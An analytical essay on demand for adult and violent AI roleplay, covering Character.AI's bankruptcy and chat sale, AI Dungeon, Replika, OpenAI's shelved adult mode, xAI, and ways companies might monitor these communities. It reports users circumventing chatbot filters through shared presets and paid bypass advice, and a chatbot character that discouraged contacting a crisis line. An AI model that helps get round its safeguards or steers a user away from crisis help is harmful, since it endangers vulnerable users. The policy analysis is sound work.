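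The keenest users are hard to serve profitably because they cost the most. By the formula above, 100 exchanges in a day use about a million tokens. The median price across types of use on OpenRouter was $0.73 per million tokens, so someone who did this every day would cost about $22 a month, more than twice the price of a Character.AI subscription. Character.AI probably paid much less per token, since it had moved to cheaper chips and to open-weight models that it trained further. Sacra reports that a change in January 2026 halved its cost per token. But most of its heavy users paid nothing, so even a small cost per user was hard to recover.

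Many people wanted to use Character.AI for free, but too few would pay what it cost to provide. According to the October declaration, it had about 12 million users a month and average use of 120 minutes a day. That shortfall in revenue could change as computing gets cheaper. The company's monthly computing bill fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, although some of the drop may reflect a smaller audience.

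Some rivals may already have found a cheaper way to serve the same demand. Sacra estimates that Chai, a companion app with over 10 million users, brings in about $40 million a year, partly by using smaller models of its own. This is about 33 cents per user per month, close to what Character.AI earned in its best month (27 to 44 cents, depending on whether it had 20 million or 12 million users). If Chai is in better financial health than Character.AI, lower costs are a more likely reason than keener customers. Replika, another companion app, has fewer users but earns more from each, mainly through subscriptions. These are revenue estimates, and we would need reliable profit figures for either company to show that the business works.

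Grok's popularity for sexual material hasn't clearly brought it commercial success either. IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'* cites a Recon Analytics survey of more than 260,000 American AI users, which put paid adoption of Grok at 0.174% in the second quarter of 2026. App downloads fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. People may have come for the novelty and lost interest, or been content with what they could get for free.

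Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In the December 2026 auction, the winning bidder offered just over $32 million for the platform, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. The full bid is about 3% of the 2023 valuation but more than three times the planned $10 million starting bid that Harrison Dupré reported, so at least one investor expects the platform or its data to be worth something.

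The bankruptcy is even weaker evidence about demand for the things AI companies refuse. Character.AI filtered sexual content, and many of its users complained about the filter. People who declined to pay $9.99 a month were turning down the filtered version, and some of them may have been paying for an unfiltered one elsewhere.

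## Has this demand changed companies' safety policies?

Since 2021, some AI companies have relaxed their rules on adult and violent fiction, and user demand probably contributed. Over the same years, companies and governments tightened the rules on children, real people and self-harm. OpenAI had the most prominent plan to give adults what they were asking for, but it has never launched.

Users who dislike a company's rule can complain or, if that fails, leave for a supplier with looser rules. A rival that notices them leaving may relax its own rules to attract them, which gives the first company a commercial reason to do the same. But departures can also reduce the pressure to change, because the people who most want explicit fiction are likely to leave first, and those who stay have less to complain about.

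Whether this demand changes a company's policies also depends on the company's size. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and allowing explicit stories would attract 1% more. Those 100,000 people would add $24 million a year, only 1% of existing subscription revenue, and one bad lawsuit or a few lost business customers could cancel the gain. For a start-up with a dozen employees, $24 million a year would be a fortune. The same demand can therefore create new suppliers long before it changes a large company's policies.

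### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

The first big public fight was over AI Dungeon, made by the Utah start-up Latitude. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game attracted 100,000 players in December 2019, its first month, and some soon discovered it was good at sexual scenes. In July 2020, Latitude began using GPT-3, a more powerful model from OpenAI. OpenAI made most customers filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude.

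OpenAI says that a new monitoring system showed in spring 2021 that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and that it told Latitude to act. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned of such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI. Either way, OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid them. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked fantasy violence and sex between adults, or quickly build its own filter. It chose to build one, which it switched on in late April.

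The filter worked badly. Players complained that it flagged an "8-year-old laptop", and they were furious that staff would read the private stories it flagged. One player quoted by Utah Business thought almost everyone would accept a ban on underage content, but feared that Latitude would keep extending it. Latitude also banned some players for passages they hadn't written. Players found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude then found that OpenAI's original model also contained unsafe data.

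*Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) describes a security flaw that exposed what players had typed. The person who found the flaw downloaded every adventure from four days in April. The analysis left out everything the model had written and counted at most five adventures per player. Of the remaining 188,000 adventures, 46.3% contained at least one word the analyst considered not safe for work, and 31.4% contained a word with only a sexual meaning.

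The analyst called these figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. But a single listed word was enough to count a whole adventure, so the figures may also include stories with one crude joke. One player could account for five adventures, so the figures don't support the analyst's suggestion that almost half of the players wrote such stories. Still, 31% is about twice the share of roleplay that OpenRouter's classifier labelled as adult, even though AI Dungeon was a general adventure game.

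The complaints changed how Latitude enforced its rules. It stopped reading private stories in August 2021 and says players persuaded it to. It also changed its main AI provider, and AI Dungeon later let players choose among safe, moderate and mature settings. Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving children.

Other players left AI Dungeon. Paige (2026), in *NovelAI*, reports that a small group from its community founded a rival, NovelAI, and that AI Dungeon's rating on Google's app store fell from 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks. NovelAI opened to the public on June 16 and promises an "unprecedented level of freedom" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It soon had 40,000 registered users and over 10,000 subscribers, according to CoreWeave, which supplied its computing and had a reason to advertise its success. AI Dungeon had about 20,000 players a day, so losing even half that many subscribers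 would have hurt, but nobody has shown how many of NovelAI's subscribers came from AI Dungeon.

NovelAI is a good example of lead users becoming a supplier. But the first effect AI Dungeon's players had on OpenAI's own policy was to make it stricter.

### Character.AI and Pygmalion

Character.AI added a filter on sexual content shortly after it launched in September 2022, according to the entry *CharacterAI* in Fanlore, a fan-written encyclopedia. The official Reddit forum did not allow discussion of the filter, so users started two others. A petition for an optional adult setting gathered over 20,000 signatures in three months.

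Character.AI never offered the adult setting. It had said in January 2023 that it would never support pornography, though it was working on villains who weren't always calm and polite. That April, PiunikaWeb (2023) predicted that the company would probably give in and sell the setting to subscribers. This was a reasonable forecast because users were demanding the setting loudly, some were offering to pay, and the company had no revenue. When 404 Media later asked about the company's filters, a spokesperson repeated that it would not support pornographic content "at any point in the future".

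Some users built a replacement through Pygmalion, a project to make open models for roleplay. Its founders described themselves in PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion Guide and FAQ* as "deprived of freedom by other chatbot services". From December 2022, they asked people to export their Character.AI conversations and donate them as training data. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes the donations that contributors agreed to make public, which comprise 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters and about a million messages. Half had 10 turns or fewer, but the average was 40, and the longest had 11,491.

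Within months of Character.AI's launch, its users had donated logs that Pygmalion used to fine-tune competing models, which people could run themselves. The dataset doesn't show how many of the donors wanted explicit stories. The most common labels on its characters were anime, fantasy and action, and the donors came from a community with many anime fans.

Open-weight models made it easier for later suppliers to start, because a small company no longer needed to train a model from scratch or get OpenAI's permission. Fortune reports that Chub launched its own chat service in July 2023 on Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had just released. These services gave people who disliked Character.AI's filter an alternative, but Character.AI kept its rule against pornography.

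### Replika's removal and partial reversal

The companion app Replika had encouraged this demand. Motherboard reports that the app's advertisements promoted a paid version with "spicy selfies", although by 2021 some users were already complaining of unwanted sexual advances from their companions. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority took action against Replika, and at about the same time the app blocked erotic roleplay with its companions.

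Many customers were distraught. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man whose chatbot companion of three years, listed in the app as his wife, suddenly started rebuffing him. The Decoder reports that Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, said the company couldn't yet make unfiltered conversations safe for everyone.

About seven weeks later, Kuyda restored erotic roleplay for Replika users who had signed up before February 1, but not for newer customers. She also promised to develop a separate app for romance. Kuyda said that only a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

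The 2% figure may understate demand, because she had announced the option only the evening before she gave it. Replika had over 2 million active users and about 250,000 paying subscribers, according to PiunikaWeb. If the eligible users were those 2 million, 2% would be 40,000 people. That equals 16% of the subscribers, who are a relevant comparison because erotic roleplay had been a paid feature.

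Replika is the clearest case of users changing a company's policy on sexual content. Eugenia Kuyda, its chief executive, said when she announced the change that customers' stories of loss had persuaded her. But these were ordinary customers who wanted a feature restored, and few of them had modified anything. Modders had much less influence over companies that had never sold what the modders wanted.

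### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI raised the possibility of adult content in May 2024, in the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, a new version allowed erotica and gore in "appropriate contexts", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists sexual content involving minors as the only category the new rules prohibit absolutely.

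OpenAI gave users some credit for influencing its policy. A forum thread, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, quotes its statement that "many users and developers expressed support" for a "grown-up mode" after the first version of the model spec came out. In the same passage, OpenAI ruled out sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people).

ChatGPT still refused much of what the new rules seemed to allow. A complaint on OpenAI's forum titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* received 111 likes. In *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content*, another user proposed a paid adult tier and pointed out that Grok, a more accommodating rival, already had a "Love companion".

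In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults, in order to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025). When people objected, he said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

Money was one suspected motive. An Associated Press headline quotes a dating chatbot expert as saying that erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money" (O'Brien, 2025). A commentator in Fortune thought the company was signalling to the users who had demanded the change. Users had shown their influence a few months earlier, when OpenAI replaced a popular model, GPT-4o, then brought it back after people who missed it campaigned for its return.

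Altman had promised the adult mode for December. That month, OpenAI's head of applications moved it to the first quarter of 2026 because the company wanted to get better at predicting users' ages first (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*). In early March, OpenAI delayed it again. A spokesperson said other work was a higher priority for more users (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*).

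On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models previously trained to avoid sexual content were hard to train to produce it reliably. When engineers used data that included sexual material, the models also described illegal acts, and those descriptions were hard to filter out.

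Advisers warned that users of ChatGPT's planned adult mode could form unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT might become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some staff doubted that erotica had anything to do with the company's mission. One person reportedly left over it, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside".

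OpenAI's age checks weren't ready either. The Next Web puts their error rate at about 10%, and heise online at over 10%. If a service had 10 million users, a million of them under 18, and its checks misjudged 10% of each group, it would let 100,000 minors into the adult mode and keep 900,000 adults out. Requiring stronger evidence of adulthood would let in fewer minors but turn away more adults. Neither report breaks down OpenAI's errors by group.

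OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. Demand had led OpenAI to include the idea in its written rules and its chief executive to make a public promise, but OpenAI had not released the product.

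### xAI's companions

xAI made the opposite choice. In July 2025, it gave Grok an animated companion called Ani, who flirted with users and became more sexual as they kept chatting. Altman's announcement came three months later. That order of events fits the idea that a looser rival can put pressure on a stricter company, but OpenAI had been considering adult content for more than a year by then, and it never said that xAI had influenced it.

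OpenAI and xAI also had different things to lose. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and a large business selling to other companies. Grok had far fewer paying users, and sexual content helped it stand out. Even if OpenAI's investors were right that the upside was small for OpenAI, it could have been large for xAI.

A company can refuse to meet this demand for years without ending it, because a smaller rival has more reason to offer what users want. The rival's example won't necessarily persuade the larger company to change its policy, especially if it shows how badly meeting the demand can turn out.

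### When hobbyists were right about demand and the law intervened

Sexual images of real people are a useful comparison because hobbyists were also early to make them with AI. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and other hobbyists soon had software to make their own. In 2019, an app called DeepNude generated fake nude images from photographs of women. Its makers withdrew it within days, but copies survived, and many similar "nudify" apps and websites followed.

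The early hobbyists were lead users in the sense that they wanted what mainstream users would later want. Around the start of 2026, people on X publicly asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the resulting images showed children. Making such images had once required special software, but users could now do it with a one-line request to a mainstream chatbot.

Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. xAI first limited some image features to paying users, and in mid-January said it would stop Grok from showing real people in revealing clothes. In 2025, the United States had already made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The European Commission announced that an EU ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began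 to apply on December 2, 2026.

The EU's ban closes off the legal market in a large part of the world, though it can't remove software that people already have on their own computers and is too new to judge how well it works. A forecaster who asked only whether demand would spread would have missed the ban. The victims of these images had not consented and could complain to police, journalists and politicians, whereas an explicit story about two invented adults has no such victim.

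xAI's own record shows the difference. It retreated on images of real people, but adult roleplay was still part of Grok's traffic when The Information reported on it in June 2026.

### Lawsuits, children and companion laws

The strongest pressure on Character.AI came from families. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son Sewell, the first case of its kind. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that reporters soon afterwards found characters on the site devoted to suicide. One character discouraged a reporter from contacting a real crisis line. In 2025, a parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the app store rated Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and up when her autistic son downloaded it.

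Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes that more families sued. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, starting with a limit of two hours a day. It told Fortune that questions from regulators were part of the reason. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

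Teenagers had been among the site's keenest users and had asked for fewer restrictions, but the company gave up their business even though it badly needed revenue. Adults had complained about the filter for three years and still had no adult setting.

New laws on companion chatbots push in the same direction. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to make clear that the companion isn't human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's adds protections for users known to be minors, including measures against sexually explicit images. Neither law stops adults from writing explicit fiction with a chatbot.

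OpenAI has also tightened its rules for teenagers. It added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec in December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*). In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stricter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. According to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026), the teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user.

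Stricter rules don't guarantee a safer product. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested the teen version of ChatGPT and found that its safeguards weren't working as promised. So a study of written policies alone would overstate how much protection teenagers have gained and how much freedom adults gained from the 2025 Model Spec.

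### China's wider restrictions

Chinese rules go further because they cover sexual text for adults. Yicai's *大模型被调成小黄文生成器，AI“聊黄”正滋生灰产* (2026) describes a large online community that shares roleplay prompts for DeepSeek and other models, where popular posts receive thousands of likes. In April 2025, the internet regulator began a campaign against AI misuse, including undressing tools and erotic text. Rules on humanlike chatbots, in force since July 15, 2026, forbid pornographic content and bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives.

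In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two people behind Alien Chat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed, and there was still no final judgment by June 2026.

According to figures in the case, Alien Chat had 116,000 registered users, and 24,000 of them (about 21%) had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, or about 150 yuan (roughly $20) each. Only about 1.4% of Character.AI's monthly users seem to have subscribed. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Alien Chat's includes anyone who ever paid and Character.AI's covers a single month. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that people may pay more readily for an app that allows explicit chat than for one that filters it.

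The restrictions haven't ended the demand. Yicai found sellers charging 6.9 to 48 yuan for advice on getting around the models' limits, and some had made over a hundred sales.

### Which kinds have gained ground?

| Kind of behaviour | Change in policy since 2021 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal adult fiction | Looser at some companies | OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec and xAI's companions, but OpenAI shelved its adult mode and China prosecutes suppliers |
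| Violent or cruel fiction | Somewhat looser | OpenAI's Model Spec allows gore in suitable contexts |
| Harm to the user | Stricter, especially for minors | Character.AI's age ban, ChatGPT's teen version, companion laws |
| Wrongs to others | Stricter | OpenAI's 2021 ban on sexual stories about children, the EU's nudification ban |
| Criminal instructions | No sign of loosening | OpenAI's usage policies still forbid weapons development |

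Companies have relaxed their rules on violent fiction with the least controversy. No large company seems to have faced a backlash for allowing a convincing murderer in a story, and accounts of why OpenAI shelved the adult mode hardly mention violence. Sexually explicit fiction has attracted far more attention, and the changes that allowed more of it are easier to reverse.

OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, in a copy from October 2025, the month of Altman's announcement, still prohibited intimate content made without consent and the promotion of self-harm. At least some of the people asking for erotica wanted such limits to stay. *Let Adults Choose*, a forum post in favour of the adult mode, agreed that OpenAI must always forbid weapon-making and revenge deepfakes. One post can't represent a whole community, but it shows that people can oppose one refusal without opposing all of them.

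### Did hobbyists cause the changes?

Users clearly caused two of these policy changes: Latitude stopped reading private stories, and Replika restored erotic roleplay. Both companies acted within months and said publicly that users had persuaded them. Both groups of users were paying customers or regular players reacting to a sudden loss.

The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's 2025 rules. OpenAI cited support from users and developers, but by its own account that support came after it had raised the idea. It didn't mention roleplay modders, and it didn't need them to discover the demand, because, as O'Brien notes, sexual content had been a top attraction of AI tools almost from the start of the 2022 boom. Modders were probably a small part of a much larger group asking for the same thing.

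Roleplay modding communities had more effect on which products were available than on companies' safety policies. NovelAI and Pygmalion exist because users were unhappy with a filter, and such projects gave later users an alternative to the big companies. These projects may even have made it easier for those companies to keep their rules, by taking in the people most likely to complain.

AI Dungeon's players were writing erotica in December 2019, more than four years before OpenAI publicly considered allowing it and almost six years before Altman promised it. Anyone watching them could have correctly predicted lasting pressure on mainstream companies. But a prediction that those companies would give in by the end of 2026 would have been right about xAI and, so far, wrong about OpenAI.

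## Should AI companies monitor these communities?

AI companies should monitor roleplay communities, but mostly by reading public posts and counting activity on their own services without identifying users. They should read an individual's chats only when they have specific evidence of serious harm. People use "monitoring" for all three practices, which detect different things and intrude on users to very different degrees.

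### Reading public forums

An employee or a program can read what hobbyists post on Reddit, public Discord servers and file-sharing sites, and track their complaints, the models they recommend and the purposes of their newest presets. One or two people could probably follow the main English-language forums, so this costs little. Reading these posts also covers open-weight models run at home, whose use never appears in a company's logs.

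Posts are a poor measure of how people use AI, because people with a grievance post more than others and people with criminal plans may post nothing. Programs that sort posts also make mistakes, as Ma and colleagues found when they checked theirs.

A company that reads these forums for trends shouldn't start watching particular people. Someone who posts publicly about their loneliness didn't write the post for a company's safety team. A company that joins private servers under false names or keeps files on individual posters is investigating people, and it needs a much better reason for that than studying trends.

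### Counting without reading the chats

A company can also measure its own traffic in aggregate. Anthropic described an early system for this in *Clio* (2024), and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains how it works. A language model describes each chat, such as by stating what the user asked for, and is told to leave out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and drops any cluster with too few chats or users, such as fewer than 50 chats. Another model grades each cluster's summary from 1 (contains names or other identifying details) to 5 (contains only general details). An analyst might learn that 4,000 chats were about romances between rival knights without reading any of them.

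A company could use its own usage data to learn things it can't learn from forums, such as how often roleplayers press for criminal methods that really work and which harmless stories its filters block. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it reported that the system had helped it find harmless conversations that its safety classifiers had wrongly flagged, including ordinary Dungeons & Dragons play.

The minimum cluster size protects privacy but hides rare events. In a sample of a million chats, a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 chats appears 100 times and stays in the results, while one that occurs once in 100,000 appears ten times and is left out. Aggregate analysis therefore works well for measuring demand for romance but poorly for finding the few people who want a weapon.

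Some privacy risk also remains. *Clio* acknowledges that personal details could slip through several stages, and that totals could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. A finding that users of one preset mostly write captivity scenes could embarrass everyone known to use it.

Anthropic later used Clio in its 2025 study of companionship, and other researchers have tested and tried to improve its privacy. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack meant to extract private information from Clio's results. A minimum cluster size protects privacy best when the chats come from unrelated people. In principle, someone with enough accounts could fill a cluster with invented chats that resemble a target's, so that the target is the only real person in it. Urania, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results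 would be almost the same with or without any one chat. The noise makes the results less detailed, especially for small groups.

### Investigating accounts

To stop a particular person, a company has to connect chats to an account. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company handles child sexual abuse material. Software compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and classifiers screen for new ones. Trained staff review material only after a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI bans people who upload or request such material and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hub.

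These investigations have found behaviour that people would be unlikely to discuss on a forum. OpenAI saw some users upload abuse images as part of a fictional sexual roleplay, and others try to generate stories that put children in sexual situations. It bans accounts for both.

The number of reports to NCMEC doesn't show how many people did this. In an account of its reporting for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or file. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools, adds that reports may rise simply because more companies get better at detecting abuse.

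### What companies could learn early

Some sexual roleplay services have run on stolen computing. Krebs on Security reported in 2024 that Permiso, a security company, had deliberately exposed one of its own cloud keys, the code that lets software use an account and run up charges on it. Within minutes, someone was using the key to run a roleplay service. Over two days, the service generated more than 75,000 AI replies. Nearly all were sexual, and some involved child sexual abuse. Permiso could see this because it had turned on chat logging, which many cloud customers leave off. Sysdig, another security company, estimated that such thefts could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

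Microsoft sued a group over a similar business, in a case that became public in January 2025. It accused the group of collecting its customers' exposed credentials, getting around the safeguards on its AI services and reselling the access. In February it named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case was mainly about images, including sexual images of celebrities.

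A cloud company can often catch this kind of theft without reading any stories. For example, an account that usually sends 200 requests a day is suspicious if it suddenly sends 40,000.

Developers can also learn early from forums that a safeguard is failing. If thousands of people download a preset that promises fewer refusals in the week after a model's release, the model may have a weakness that its developer's own tests missed. New kinds of harm can also appear on forums, as when Graphika found self-harm communities turning chatbots into "self-harm buddies".

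Monitoring may also reveal needs that a company could safely meet. The teenagers in Blake and colleagues' study complained that a filter blocked punches and dragon attacks. If a company fixed this, fewer people would have a reason to learn how to get around its filter, and those still trying would be more likely to want something dangerous.

### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced new measures against child sexual abuse material in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. ChatGPT now interrupts people who try to find such material, explains the consequences and directs them to help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI may restrict access for longer,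 close the account or report the person to the authorities.

The pause lets OpenAI respond without banning the user, which is useful when a flag may be wrong. An innocent roleplayer still loses the deleted conversation, which could be a story they had worked on for months.

OpenAI also released an image classifier, free to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing classifier while finding about as many abusive ones. If so, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be right (1 / 0.52). At one company that tried the tool, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These are different measures, but a company would be unwise to assume it will match another's reported accuracy.

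The classifier also misses abusive images of some children more often than of others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that it caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for other racial groups. We know this only because OpenAI published the results. Other makers of such classifiers have not published theirs, so their classifiers could be better or worse.

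Most roleplay is text, so an image classifier is little help with it. Software may have to work out a character's age from hints in the story, and most character descriptions on Character.AI don't state an age.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent chats if abuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million chats and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive chats and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. That gives 9,000 correct flags and 99,900 false ones:

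P(abusive | flagged) = 9,000 / (9,000 + 99,900) ≈ 8%

The classifier also misses 1,000 abusive chats. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 3,600 hours.

The result depends on both the classifier and how common abuse is. A second check on the flagged chats helps a great deal. The last row of the table assumes that this check keeps the flag on 90% of the abusive chats and 10% of the innocent ones.

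| Situation | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Abuse is a tenth as common | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| A second check on flagged chats | 8,100 | 9,990 | 45% |

The second check lets 900 more abusive chats through. It would work less well if both checks made the same mistakes, such as confusing a story about surviving abuse with one that celebrates abuse.

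Frequent roleplayers would be falsely flagged most often because they start so many chats. If each innocent chat had a 1% chance of being flagged, someone who started 300 in a year would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors aren't independent, as this calculation assumes they are, and they probably fall mostly on people who write dark fiction. A rule that punished repeated flags without checking them could ban people for writing a lot of horror.

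### What people do when they feel watched

Some people will stop writing lawful stories if they think a stranger might read them. AI Dungeon's players objected so strongly that Latitude stopped reading their private stories. Nobody seems to have measured how many roleplayers censor themselves. It would be hard to measure this from a company's logs, which don't record the stories people decided not to write.

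Some users will move to models on their own computers, though probably not many, since online models write better and a lot of people lack the hardware. But those who leave may include the people with the most to hide. If 5% of ordinary users left and half of the abusive ones did, the share of abusive users on the service would fall by almost half, even though nobody had stopped their abusive use. The company's figures would improve, but the people who left would no longer see its warnings or offers of help.

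That is a good reason not to investigate people for writing explicit or violent fiction about adults, but a weak reason to ignore someone who uploads images of child abuse. A company shouldn't help produce such material even if the person can get it elsewhere.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Intimate records can also end up with someone the user never chose. Character.AI kept every exchange on its servers, and conversations could last for months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When the company went bankrupt in October 2026, these records were among the assets it had for sale.

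*Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered sexually explicit exchanges involving children and adults, and chats in which people told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address. The sale also included risk scores for users whom Character.AI had flagged, so the company's safety monitoring had added to the sensitive information a buyer could get.

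Users had been led to expect something else. Character.AI's privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character promising testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms and, at the very least, to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information, reports Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential, then disclosed that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.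 The proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. Promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* says that adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts and associated data will not. Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs intends to run the service, and says the new owner is committed to its privacy standards. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the company expects to complete it around December 31. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the court has also appointed an independent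 privacy expert to review the sale.

The states therefore seem likely to get much of what they wanted for children, and less for adults. But the exclusion depends on the age attached to an account. Chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 15 could still go to the buyer, and so could the chats of a child who gave a false date of birth. The attorneys general had specifically objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors.

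Character.AI would have stored most of these records even without a safety team to monitor them, because roleplayers want their old chats so that they can continue their stories. Not every buyer needs the records, either. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) notes that Disney's separate deal left out users' data and chats.

### Safeguards

A company should start with the methods that reveal the least about people, such as looking for sudden jumps in use to find stolen accounts and using totals to measure demand. It should investigate individuals only when there is a likely victim, as with the abuse of a real child, a credible threat or theft, or when someone makes a serious attempt to get instructions for a weapon. An explicit story about invented adults may break a company's rules, but the software can decline to write it without staff reading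 the user's other chats.

Because so many flags are wrong, a trained person should check the evidence before the company closes an account or reports someone. Users need a way to appeal, and the company should keep a removed story long enough to restore it if the appeal succeeds. The company should publish how many chats it flags, how many flags its reviewers uphold and how often appeals succeed. It should give these figures separately for each kind of behaviour, because a single total for "unsafe content" would not show that a filter worked well on abuse images but badly on horror stories.

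Companies should delete risk scores and reviewers' copies after a fixed period, unless the law requires them to keep something as evidence. They should also let users delete their own chats permanently. A privacy policy may not survive a bankruptcy. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". A future owner can't obtain data that the company has already deleted.

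### What to track in public forums

Forum reading will be informative only if a company decides in advance what it would count as a sign of wider demand. Four indicators seem most useful:

1. New people asking. The number of different authors matters more than the number of posts, and requests from people who have never modified anything matter most.
2. The same request elsewhere. It should also appear in app reviews, in forums for ordinary chatbot users and in the company's totals of refused requests.
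3. Persistence. Interest that lasts three months after a new model or a filter change is better evidence than a week of anger.
4. Acceptance of a safe version. If people stop asking once a service offers convincing villains who give no working advice, they probably wanted better fiction.

To assess its safeguards, the company could track how soon after a model's release a widely shared preset gets around its refusals, and how long each fix works. If presets got around refusals sooner with each release, that would be a warning even if the number of complaints stayed the same.

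The company should also track how well each forum predicts what ordinary users will ask for, much as Anderson and colleagues did with shoppers. Suppose it writes down 20 requests from each of two forums and checks two years later which ones ordinary users have started making. If 8 from the first forum have spread and only 1 from the second, the first deserves far more attention, even if the second is larger and louder.

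## Should AI companies work with these communities?

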